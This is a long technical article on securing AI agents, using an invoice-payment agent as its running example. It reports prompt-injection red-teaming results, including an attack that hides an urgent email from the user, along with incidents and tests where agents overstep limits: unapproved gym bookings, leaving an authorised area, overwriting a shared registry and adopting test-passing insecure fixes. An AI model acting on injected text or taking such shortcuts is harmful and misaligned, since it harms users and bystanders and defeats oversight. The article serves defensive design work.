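The best public evidence on prompt injection by people comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. The primary paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or roughly 3%, succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models.

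An attack usually succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the answer looks normal to the user.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Models with similar scores on a science test differed widely in how often attackers fooled them, so capability was a poor guide to how well a model resisted attack. When the organisers tried successful attacks on other models, those that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

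Dziemian and colleagues warn that these rates are an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn and do not measure how often attacks happen in practice. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while an attacker emailing invoices to a company knows much less.

An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance, and 69 attempts give an even chance. A filter that halves the success rate to 0.5% only raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance to about 138, which is a small obstacle to someone who only has to send one email per attempt.

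Real attempts aren't independent, though. Some situations are easy to exploit and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts gain less than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measurements for strong attacks on that model, which the table compares with the formula:

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula, starting from 4.7% |
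|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is reasonably accurate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates attackers' success over 100. Even so, a model that resisted 95% of single attempts failed more often than not over 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports that success also rose with repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. A buyer should therefore ask for results at several numbers of attempts, on the kind of work the agent will do.

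*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, also identifies persistence and scale as the main threat from indirect injection, ahead of the success of any single attempt. The company may not notice the failed attempts either, because an agent that resists an attack will often continue its task without openly refusing the planted instructions. In tests with *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such instructions, an AI judge found 19.6% of attacked runs compromised on average, but no model refused openly in more than 1% of runs.

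Newer models resist human attackers much better than older ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that in Gray Swan's more general test attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think human attackers may be close to the limit of what they can find, so they had teams of AI agents search for attacks and share notes. The most robust of the seven models they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, held out in 87 of 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts, but in only 66 when they had the full 320. Each of the three models with publicly downloadable weights held out in one scenario.

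The 34% failure rate doesn't predict how often an invoice agent would fail, because the test was harsh. The researchers switched off the usual defences around the Gemini models and gave the attacking agents a score after every attempt. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions, such as logging a health reading, so a model couldn't resist an attack by recognising the action as dangerous. Attackers using a weaker model than Argon had almost no success against it within 150 attempts.

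Still, an attacker who can't see inside the company might test attacks on the same model elsewhere and send the company only an invoice that worked. In the competition, at least half of the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again when the organisers repeated them. The best and worst models differ enough in how well they resist attacks to matter when choosing one. But for any action whose consequences the company couldn't tolerate, it should assume in its threat model that an injection will eventually succeed, and identify what would stop the action if the model doesn't.

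### When nobody is attacking

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo that. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate linked the case to specification gaming, which is finding a shortcut that meets the stated goal but goes against its intention. The six agencies had already given the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart.

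A filter for prompt injection would have found nothing in the gym case, since the user's request was innocent. The harm also fell on the gym and the other customer, who had never chosen to use an agent. A company's threat model should therefore include other people's agents. For example, a supplier's agent told to get invoices paid faster might well try something in the company's supplier portal that no human supplier would bother with.

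A company can look for shortcuts its agent might take by asking what the agent could do when following the proper procedure would mean missing its target. Suppose the company judges the invoice agent by the share of invoices it pays within a day, and an invoice arrives without a purchase order number. The agent could pass the invoice to the accounts staff and miss the target, or it could attach another open order for the same amount. The payment system would then find a matching order and pay the invoice. The team would miss this problem if it looked only for hostile content, because the agent can take the shortcut without being misled by an outsider's text.

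Tests on Beam suggest that an agent is more likely to exceed its limits when it can't complete its task within them. Gray Swan gave the model security exercises in which it had to find a hidden item while staying within an authorised area. It left the area in four of five runs when that was the only way to succeed, and in none of five when it could succeed inside. It also overwrote a shared software registry in three of five runs where nothing else would unblock its task, according to Reflection's report. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but a company can easily reduce the risk by giving the agent a simple way to stop and hand over a task, and by counting a correct handover as a success.

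An agent can also pick up a shortcut from another source. In another of Gray Swan's tests, an internal forum offered an insecure fix that would pass the tests, and Beam adopted it in six of 44 runs, according to Reflection's report. Li and colleagues warn that when agents share a workspace or a memory, one agent's errors can spread to the others and persist.

This matters for our company if copies of the invoice agent share notes. One copy might record that attaching a similar purchase order gets an invoice approved, and hundreds of others would then read that note before starting work. The threat model should therefore list notes from other agents as untrusted content. When a bad payment is blocked, someone should also delete the note, because otherwise the next copy would still find it.

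Many failures involve neither an attacker nor a shortcut. Li and colleagues point out that recovery mechanisms may repeat an action, and that an agent may store an incorrect fact and rely on it later. For instance, the payment system might pay an invoice but reply so slowly that the harness treats the payment as failed and sends the request again. The payment system can prevent a second payment by rejecting invoice numbers it has already paid, which also works for programs without AI.

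### Two lists to check against

A team that invents its own paths will miss some, so it helps to compare the result with a published list. The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The two match only loosely:

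| Agencies' category | What it covers | Nearest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access, stolen identities, confused deputies | Identity and privilege abuse; tool misuse |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, permissions checked only at start-up, weak separation between systems | Supply-chain vulnerabilities; unexpected code execution |
| Behaviour | Shortcuts, deception, manipulation by attackers | Agent goal hijack |
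| Structural | Faults and attacks that spread among connected agents and tools | Insecure communication between agents; cascading failures; memory and context poisoning; rogue agents |
| Accountability | Decisions that nobody can trace or explain | None |

Most of OWASP's entries name something an attacker does or exploits, while the agencies' categories name the part of the system where the weakness lies. Goal hijack, which includes prompt injection, is first on OWASP's list. The agencies treat prompt injection as one of several techniques under behaviour, where they write more about agents that go wrong on their own. The agencies' list is better for finding cases like the gym booking.

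The agencies' clearest addition is accountability. In their example, several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and the records are too fragmented to show which agent caused the error. Attacks rarely begin with fragmented records, which may be why OWASP has no entry for the problem, but a company with such records can't tell what to fix. OpenAI's own list has eight classes of attack and failure, one of which is tampering with controls and audit records.

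OWASP's remaining entry, human-agent trust exploitation, has no counterpart among the five categories. It covers cases where people believe or approve something because an agent presented it convincingly. The agencies recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling. The invoice company would have good reason to use it, because a team that worked only from the five categories could easily examine every payment the agent can make and overlook its messages to the clerks.

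## Giving an agent an identity and limited authority

The payment system in that threat model can reject an unknown account without relying on the agent. To reject a payment outside the agent's task, it needs to identify the agent making the request, whom the agent is acting for, and which task the request is part of.

### Borrowed accounts and shared keys

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's account. The head of accounts payable could log in on her laptop and leave the agent to work in her session. The agent would have all of her access, which may include payroll and contracts. The log would show only her name, so after a bad payment she couldn't prove that the agent had made it. NIST's identity specialists say this problem matters most in areas such as finance and the sharing of health records, where a party must not be able to deny a transaction later.

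Another shortcut is to give the agent an API key, a long string that a service issues to software. The service will accept the key from anyone who has a copy, so it doesn't prove identity, and it usually gives broad access. If three agents share a key, the log doesn't show which one acted. Cancelling the key stops all three, so people tend to put it off.

Credentials should stay out of the text the model takes in, as OpenAI recommends, because an injected instruction could otherwise get the model to copy a key into a message. The harness or a separate credential manager can attach the credential after the model has produced its request. The NIST specialists add that an agent could ask a user for a password through elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting extra information from users. MCP's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

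### What an agent's identity contains

OpenAI describes an agent's identity as a combination of several things. For the invoice agent, the main ones are:

| Part | Example | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The harness version, model version and tools in the bill of materials | The company updates any of them |
| Running instance | One copy of the agent on one server | The copy shuts down, perhaps after forty seconds |
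| Task | Checking and paying one invoice | The invoice is finished |
| Person | The head of accounts payable, who started the run | Someone else takes over |

Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or vary with the task. A company can do both if it records the parts of that information separately. It can then block every copy of the agent that runs a faulty harness version, or stop only the copy that is misbehaving.

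A running copy of an agent also needs a way to prove its identity without a stored password. With SPIFFE, a service on the server inspects the program and issues it a short-lived certificate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This check would expose a tampered harness, but it would not catch an agent misled by malicious instructions in an invoice, because that agent's code is unchanged. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't inspect the model, so it has to rely on the version name the provider reports.

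The link between an agent and the person it acts for is the least settled part. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, wants standards that cryptographically bind an agent to the person who gave it authority, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of the group's comments to NIST. The coalition also wants agents to be able to act for people without handling their main credentials.

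### One payment, from sign-in to expiry

Suppose the company rebuilds the invoice agent's access along the lines OpenAI recommends. The packaging invoice, for $1,840, would then go like this:

1. The head of accounts payable signs in through the company's normal login and starts the morning's invoice run.
2. The harness starts a copy of the agent for the packaging invoice. The copy proves its identity to the company's token service.
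3. The token service issues a task token that names the copy, the head of accounts payable and the purpose of the task. The task token can't pay anything by itself.
4. The model requests the purchase order. The harness exchanges the task token for a credential that can only search purchase orders, and later for another that can only read supplier records.
5. The model requests the payment. The token service looks up the purchase order and issues a credential for one payment, to the supplier on the order, up to the amount on the order.
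6. The payment system checks the credential and pays.
7. The payment credential expires after five minutes, and the task token expires when the harness closes the task.

The document-signing renewal would fail at step 5 because it has no purchase order. The token service would not issue a credential and would instead send the request to someone who can approve a new commitment. The payment to the packaging supplier would still go through.

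The design depends on where the limits in step 5 come from. If the token service copied the supplier and amount from the agent's request, a misled agent could in effect set its own limits. Even when the limits come from the purchase order, the agent could cite the wrong open order. The loss would then be one payment to a supplier that was already expecting payment for an order, which is much better than losing $2.3 million in a day.

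Most of the information in the payment credential fits into a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens. No finished standard lists everything an agent's token should contain, but existing standards and drafts have names for most of it:

| Field | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | iss | The company's token service |
| Person the agent acts for | sub | The head of accounts payable |
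| Agent using the token | act | Invoice agent, copy 4417 |
| Resource that may accept it | aud | The payment system |
| Permitted action | authorization_details | Pay supplier 208 up to $1,840 against order 7731 |
| Task | txn | Invoice task 90126 |
| Key the agent must hold | cnf | A fingerprint of copy 4417's key |
| Issue and expiry times | iat, exp | 10:02 and 10:07 |
| Token number | jti | A unique number, so that the payment system can refuse a second use |

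The payment system first checks the issuer's signature, which would no longer match if someone had altered the token. It then checks that the token is meant for the payment system, hasn't expired and hasn't already been used for a payment, and compares the requested payment with the permitted one.

The key field protects against token theft. An ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who presents it. The Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protocol also requires the agent to sign each request with a private key that it never sends, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. DPoP doesn't protect against a misled agent, because that agent has the right key.

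The token service would issue a short-lived credential for each of the agent's 30,000 calls a month. Software can do this easily, but every payment would then depend on the token service, and attackers would have a strong reason to target it. Some older accounting systems accept only a password. For those, a separate program can hold the password and log in for the agent after checking the task token. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a healthcare deployment that kept credentials in separate programs like this for nine agents over 90 days. Automated security testing there still found four high-severity problems.

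### Acting as the user, as itself or on the user's behalf

The payment above uses the third of these arrangements:

| | Access | Audit | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as the user | Everything the user can reach | The log shows only the user | The company has to end the user's own sessions or change the user's password |
| Acts as itself | Everything the agent's account can reach, whoever is asking | The log shows the agent but not who asked | Disabling the account stops all of the agent's work |
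| Acts on the user's behalf | Only what the user, the agent and the task all allow | The log shows the user, the agent and the task | The company can cancel one task, one copy or one user's delegation |

When the agent acts on someone's behalf, it can do only what the person's, the agent's and the task's permissions all allow. The head of accounts payable can see payroll, but an agent without that permission can't see it on their behalf. A clerk who isn't allowed to release payments can't get the agent to release one either, which prevents the simplest kind of confused deputy problem.

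This arrangement doesn't fit well when a task continues after the person who started it has logged off, or when one agent serves several people at once. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats both as separate use cases. The company would need to decide, for instance, whether a run should continue if the head of accounts payable leaves her job at noon. Stopping it is safer, provided a colleague with the same authority can restart it.

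Having an agent act under its own identity can be reasonable when no particular person requested the work. For example, a nightly search for duplicate invoices could run under the agent's own account with read-only access. Letting an agent act as the user is hard to justify for any task that makes payments.

### Making access easy to end

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily end its access. OpenAI warns that a token already issued to another service may still work after the task stops. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent that checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the saved results. When an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, the agent keeps using account-management functions that should have required a new permission check for each request.

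Short expiry times help because a token that nobody remembers to cancel soon stops working anyway. But an agent can still do a lot before its token expires. If an agent makes v calls a second and its token stays valid for T seconds after the company tries to cut the agent off, the agent can make up to v × T more calls. At ten calls a second, that is 36,000 calls with an hour left on the token and 3,000 with five minutes left.

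Tallam cites a 2026 analysis by Parakhin of limiting how many times an agent can use a token instead of how long the token lasts. The remaining calls then can't exceed the number allowed, however fast the agent works, and Parakhin reports a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised operations. A five-minute limit is adequate for a token that can only read one supplier's record, so Tallam goes too far in concluding that time-based revocation is "architecturally wrong for autonomous agents". For payments, though, a single-use token is better, and the payment system only has to store the ID numbers of tokens that haven't expired.

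A resource can also check with the token service before each action that the token is still valid. Cancellation then takes effect almost at once, but payments stop whenever the token service is down. The company could reasonably accept that interruption for payments and let low-risk searches rely on the expiry time. Whichever method it chooses, it should cancel a test token and try to use it, because OpenAI advises verifying that earlier access has ended.

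### When agents delegate to other agents

Suppose the company splits the work, so that a planning agent reads each invoice, a second agent matches it to an order and a third makes the payment. The planning agent has to pass some of its authority to the others, and the usual rule is that no agent may pass on more authority than it has. The matching agent gets permission only to read purchase orders, even though the planning agent can also request payments.

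Software outside the agents has to enforce this rule. The planning agent asks the token service for a token for the matching agent, and the service rejects the request if it includes any permission missing from the planning agent's own token. If the task needs more authority, OpenAI recommends pausing it and requesting a new grant or approval. The six agencies would forbid agents from changing their own privileges, and would forbid any unapproved delegation that lacks an expiry time and a record of the grants behind it.

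Checking each token separately isn't enough when a limit applies to total spending. A planning agent allowed to spend $5,000 in total could create ten payment agents and give each a $5,000 limit. Each token would be within the limit, but together they would allow $50,000. To prevent this, either the token service has to divide the $5,000 among the tokens, or the payment system has to count all ten agents' spending against a single limit.

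Long chains are also harder to check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, traces authority from a person through the company that runs the agent, a main agent and its sub-agents to a tool, and notes that this path can branch and merge. RFC 8693, the internet standard for exchanging tokens, can record each earlier agent in a chain, but only for information. The payment system may therefore base its decision on the person and the current agent, and not on the agents in between. If an earlier step passed on too much authority, the final check may not catch it.

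Newer designs put the whole chain into the token and let each agent add restrictions but not remove them. According to Tallam, one such design by Prakash rejected all 600 attacks in its tests and took about 0.05 milliseconds to verify a token. Those are good results for a prototype, though Prakash chose the attacks.

In the agencies' hypothetical example, an attacker exploited a procurement agent through a minor tool. The attack succeeded partly because the company had checked the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents had also come to rely on its output and trust its actions. With task tokens, the tool would have received a token that worked only for that tool. Other agents would have acted on an approval only if it came with a token from someone entitled to approve contracts. The attacker could still have used the tool's output to mislead the agent, but only within the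 tasks open at the time.

### What combined results can reveal

Even when every agent stays within its permissions, their combined output may reveal information the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose a manager is allowed to see team payroll totals but not individual salaries. One agent reports that a team of eight costs $720,000 a year, and another reports that the same team cost $610,000 before its newest member joined. A third agent, asked to explain the rise, subtracts the second figure from the first and tells the manager that the new employee earns $110,000.

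People can do this subtraction too, and managers of statistical databases have worried about it for decades. Agents make it easier because they can query many sources in seconds and may combine the results even when no one is trying to learn a secret. Tallam cites an attack that splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. Tallam also cites a 2026 study by Li in which agents used web search to link anonymised interviews to particular people.

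A company can label each result with the strictest restriction on any of its sources. This works when an agent merges a confidential contract into an ordinary report. It doesn't protect the salary, because the manager was allowed to see both totals. Some reporting systems block totals for groups that differ by only one person, but this requires a record of earlier queries and protects only the numbers someone thought to protect. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unsolved problems in agent authorisation are limiting combined results and enforcing decisions while the agent is running.

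For now, the practical answer is to avoid giving one task access to sources that are sensitive when combined. The invoice agent doesn't need payroll data, so the company loses nothing by withholding it. Restricting access is much harder for a general-purpose executive assistant, because people buy it to combine information from many sources.

### If prompt injection were solved

Many security people compare prompt injection to SQL injection, which developers prevent by sending commands and data to the database separately. If the analogy holds, reliably separating an agent's instructions from the content it reads would leave only familiar problems, such as passwords and permissions.

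Tallam disputes this. Even if there were no attackers and no agent could be fooled by what it reads, someone would still have to decide how much authority one agent may pass to another, whether a person may see a combined result, and whether a permission that was valid when the task began is still valid when it ends.

In the cases so far, the problem would remain even if the invoice company's model never followed an instruction from outside. The agent could still renew the document-signing subscription, because nobody told it to in the first place. The ten payment agents could still spend $50,000, and the manager could still learn the salary. If the company removed an employee from a confidential project while an agent was writing that employee a report, the agent could still deliver the report.

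It is more doubtful that the problem is new. Programs have passed authority to other programs for decades, and computer scientists worked on shrinking permissions long before language models existed. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the principles they apply is new. Tallam, however, argues that classical access control assumes human users, fixed resources and clear trust boundaries. As with single agents, the difference is that the model makes its choices at run time, in this case about which agents to involve and which results to combine.

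The evidence on how often this causes harm is also thin. Tallam, whose employer sells an AI platform for companies, offers only preliminary observations from one such platform. Tallam also cites a test of the permission system in the coding agent Claude Code, which missed 81% of the cases it should have caught. The testers deliberately made those cases ambiguous, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use.

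Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a failure of authorisation, in which an agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. If that is right, a company doesn't need to decide which problem matters more before acting. A credential that allows payments to only one supplier limits the damage from both an injected instruction and an honest mistake. The company still needs both kinds of protection, though, because a misled agent can misuse whatever authority its task requires.

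### The tokens stolen from Drift

A large theft in August 2025 shows what can happen when software holds tokens for many companies. The software was Drift, a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift's owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, let these companies connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For each connection, Drift held tokens that let it in without a password.

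According to Salesloft, an investigation by the security firm Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attacker used these tokens from about 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for more secrets, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud services. Tokens for Drift's email connection also gave the attacker access to a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

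Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. One of them, the internet-services company Cloudflare, said the attacker had taken the text of its customer-support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the attacker's first known use of them.

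Nobody had to fool a model at any point. The attacker presented valid tokens, and Salesforce accepted them. The measures in this section would have helped to different degrees:

| Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for the software | Little protection, since Drift already had one, but it let Salesforce cancel all the tokens together |
| Short expiry | Little, if the thief can also steal the longer-lived tokens that renew access |
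| A key that the holder must prove it has | Strong protection if the key was stored elsewhere, much weaker if it was in the same cloud environment |
| Narrow permissions | Much less stolen, because a chat assistant rarely needs to export every support case |
| Tokens issued only for a current task | Access only to the records of conversations then under way |

Narrow permissions would have given more protection than token expiry, the measure that guides recommend most often. Cloudflare reported that the attacker's main export took just over three minutes, so a five-minute token would have lasted long enough. Customers could have narrowed some of the permissions themselves.

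Another, simpler control is to accept credentials only from approved network addresses. The identity company Okta said this stopped someone who tried to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce account. The invoice company could do the same today by having its payment system accept the agent's credentials only from the servers where the agent runs.

### Where the standards stand

A company can already build most of the single-agent design from finished standards. OAuth covers delegated access, RFC 8693 has covered token exchange since 2020, and SPIFFE and DPoP are available. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover issuing, checking and cancelling tokens. The guidelines are for government agencies and their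 cloud providers, but much the same advice applies to a company's agents.

NIST's project on agent identity is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session description, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project aims to produce a practical guide based on demonstrations with commercially available products. The project has not yet produced a tested reference design for companies to use. Its page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still lists the status as soliciting comments. NIST has released a summary of the responses and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. In October it added a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

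The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has several relevant drafts. The NIST specialists describe Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of a task along a chain of services and help ensure that authority narrows along the way. Another group, called WIMSE, works on identities for software that runs across several systems. A draft specifically for agents, by Kasselman and colleagues, was only an individual submission when OpenAI cited it in August. Anyone can submit such a draft, so a vendor that advertises compliance with one isn't promising much.

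MCP has had authorisation rules based on OAuth since 2025. Under the November 2025 version of the specification, a client has to request a token for a particular MCP server, and the server has to reject tokens meant for any other service. The server also may not pass the client's token on to another service. These rules prevent a tool from reusing the agent's access elsewhere, which is part of what went wrong in the procurement example. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's own machine typically gets its credentials from local settings. A product can therefore support MCP fully and still use a key that never expires. The rules also don't cover whether a permitted call belongs to the agent's task, so each company has to decide that itself.

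The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect detailed answers from access systems that are still maturing. These systems fall furthest short for chains of agents. WorkOS, which sells login software, advises companies that depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer". The invoice company does not need a chain, because one agent can match and pay an invoice in three calls. Until the standards for delegation are ready, splitting that work among three agents would mostly add places where an agent could gain authority it should not have.

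## Enforcing limits at the moment of action

A narrow credential still permits some harmful actions, and many companies can't yet issue a new one for every payment, so they also need controls that check or contain each action as it happens. OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a limit in the payment system, from advisory checks, such as a second model that flags doubtful cases. It warns companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent an action that must not happen automatically.

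### What each layer can stop

Five layers can still help when an agent is mistaken or manipulated:

| Layer | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files and programs outside a set area | Misuse of the tools and files inside that area |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Contact with unapproved servers | Leaks through approved ones |
| Action gateway | Forbidden actions, wrong amounts or recipients, some dangerous sequences | Actions that take another route, and harm within the rules |
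| Rules at the affected system | Breaches of that system's limits, whoever makes the request | Requests within its limits that don't belong to the task |
| Human approval | Bad decisions that no rule anticipated | Whatever a tired or misinformed approver misses |

Each layer misses things that another would catch. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a $100 limit per transaction that tries to charge $500. A gateway would refuse the charge, but a sandbox would let it through because the agent is allowed to contact the payment service. If an approved command turns out to contain hostile code, the gateway has already allowed it, but the sandbox can still keep the code away from the rest of the computer.

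OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A limit in the payment system applies whether a request comes from the invoice agent, a clerk's home-made copy of the agent or a thief with a stolen password, while a limit in the harness applies only to requests that pass through it.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. The operating system enforces the limits, so they also apply to any other program it starts. This is especially useful for coding agents, which often run commands they have just written.

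Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code. Commands in the sandbox can change files only in the project's folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects them to approved addresses. Both restrictions are necessary. A misled agent with unrestricted network access could read a secret key and send it to an attacker, and one that could change files outside the folder could tamper with the system to escape the sandbox and then reach any network.

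The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers also keeps the real credential for the code repository outside the sandbox. When the agent submits code, a proxy attaches the credential only after checking that the code is going to the permitted branch.

A product's sandbox may cover only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file tools and any MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine restricts those too. Because "sandboxed" could describe either arrangement, a buyer should ask which parts of the agent are inside the sandbox.

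The invoice agent needs to reach only its five systems and the model provider, so a short list of approved addresses would stop it from uploading suppliers' details to a stranger's server. The list wouldn't stop the renewal or a misleading message to a clerk, because both use systems on the list. Data can also leave through an approved connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it put confidential data in a plausible message.

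Lists of addresses work even less well for agents that use a web browser, since the same website can let a visitor both read reviews and place orders. Uchibeke describes ceLLMate, a research system that translates a browser's requests into actions, such as placing an order, and blocks those its policy doesn't allow. It stopped all 12 simulated injection attacks and made the agent's requests 7% to 15% slower. Twelve attacks are too few to show how it would do against a determined attacker.

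### One decision at the gateway

An action gateway is a checkpoint outside the agent that allows, refuses or escalates each action before it takes effect. It can check the details of a request, which ordinary network controls don't do. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a network rule letting an agent reach the payment system doesn't determine which payments the agent may make.

Suppose the invoice company has no service for issuing task tokens and puts a gateway between the harness and the agent's five systems instead. Its policy for payments could fit in a small table:

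| Condition, checked in this order | Decision |
|---|---|
| The gateway can't verify the agent and its task, or someone has suspended either | Refuse |
| The account isn't on file, or the company has already paid the invoice | Refuse |
| There is no purchase order, or the agent attached the order itself during this task | Escalate to purchasing |
| The amount is above the order or above $5,000 | Escalate to accounts |
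| The payment would take the agent's daily total above $100,000 | Escalate to accounts |
| None of these | Pay |

The gateway refuses any type of action that has no policy. Now the agent finds the notice about the document-signing subscription and tries to pay $1,200 for another year:

1. The harness sends the payment request to the gateway and waits.
2. The gateway identifies the agent and task from the certificate that secures the connection. It ignores any identity written in the request, because a misled agent could put anything there.
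3. It checks the details. The supplier is on file and the amount is under $5,000, but the request has no purchase order.
4. It checks what the agent has already done in this task. The agent read the notice, searched for an order and found none. If it had attached an old order to get the payment through, the gateway would have found that here.
5. The third rule applies, so the gateway holds the payment and sends purchasing the supplier's name, the price and the length of the commitment. It also returns the reason to the harness, so that the agent can hand over the task instead of trying again.
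6. It records the request, the version of the policy, the decision and later the outcome, which the security team can use for monitoring.

The packaging invoice goes through the same checks and the gateway pays it at once.

Step 4 requires the gateway to keep a record of earlier requests, which not all gateways do. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification with working software, checks each request separately, so an agent could make many small transfers that together exceed a limit on the total amount. Uchibeke plans to fix this in the next version. OAP's specification also includes escalation, but its software doesn't yet, so companies have to build that part themselves. Tallam's design does track the session, and could stop an agent that has read a confidential file from sending anything outside the company.

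Some designs allow more than three decisions. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) adds modifying a request and deferring one until more information arrives. The invoice company could modify a request to replace the agent's payment reference, which might carry stolen data. Reducing an amount to fit the limit would be a bad idea, because the supplier would receive a partial payment with no explanation.

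A gateway is useful only if the agent cannot bypass it. OAP relies on the harness to call it before every action, and Uchibeke acknowledges that an attacker who controls the harness can skip the check. The invoice company can make bypassing the gateway harder by giving the payment credential only to the gateway and having the payment system accept connections only from it.

### What gateways stop and what they cost

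Uchibeke tested OAP with a public competition in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. None of the 879 attempts under a restrictive policy succeeded, even though several participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent.

The second result shows that fooling the model wasn't enough to get past a check outside it, but not that a company could run its business under the restrictive policy. Uchibeke describes that policy in one place as allowing no capabilities and setting a limit of $0, and in another as allowing transfers to approved recipients within a limit. If the limit was $0, the policy would have stopped every honest transfer too, and Uchibeke doesn't report how much legitimate work it blocked. Uchibeke's company also develops the software.

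The delay is small. OAP took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide, not counting network time. For the invoice agent's 30,000 calls a month, that adds up to about 27 minutes, or a sixth of a second per invoice.

The gateway's other drawbacks are larger. Oswal and Cadeddu, who sell a gateway of their own, report that connecting an agent to it takes several times as much code as running the same agent without one, although later agents can reuse most of that code. Each agent also needs a small companion program to obtain its credentials, and they call this requirement their biggest obstacle to adoption. If the gateway fails, it has to refuse every action, which stops all the agents that depend on it. Letting actions through unchecked during an outage would give an attacker a reason to cause one.

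Oswal and Cadeddu say that simpler checks inside the agent's own software are enough when the agent takes only a few fixed actions and deals with no outside parties, and when nobody else will need proof of what it did. The invoice agent fails at least the second condition, but a company with one agent can still put most of the payment policy into the payment system it already owns. The gateway becomes more worthwhile when the company has twenty agents or needs to control actions such as messages, which no payment system can check.

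### Planning before reading the invoice

A different approach stops untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this with two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the first model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads untrusted content but can't use tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the plan and passes data between the steps.

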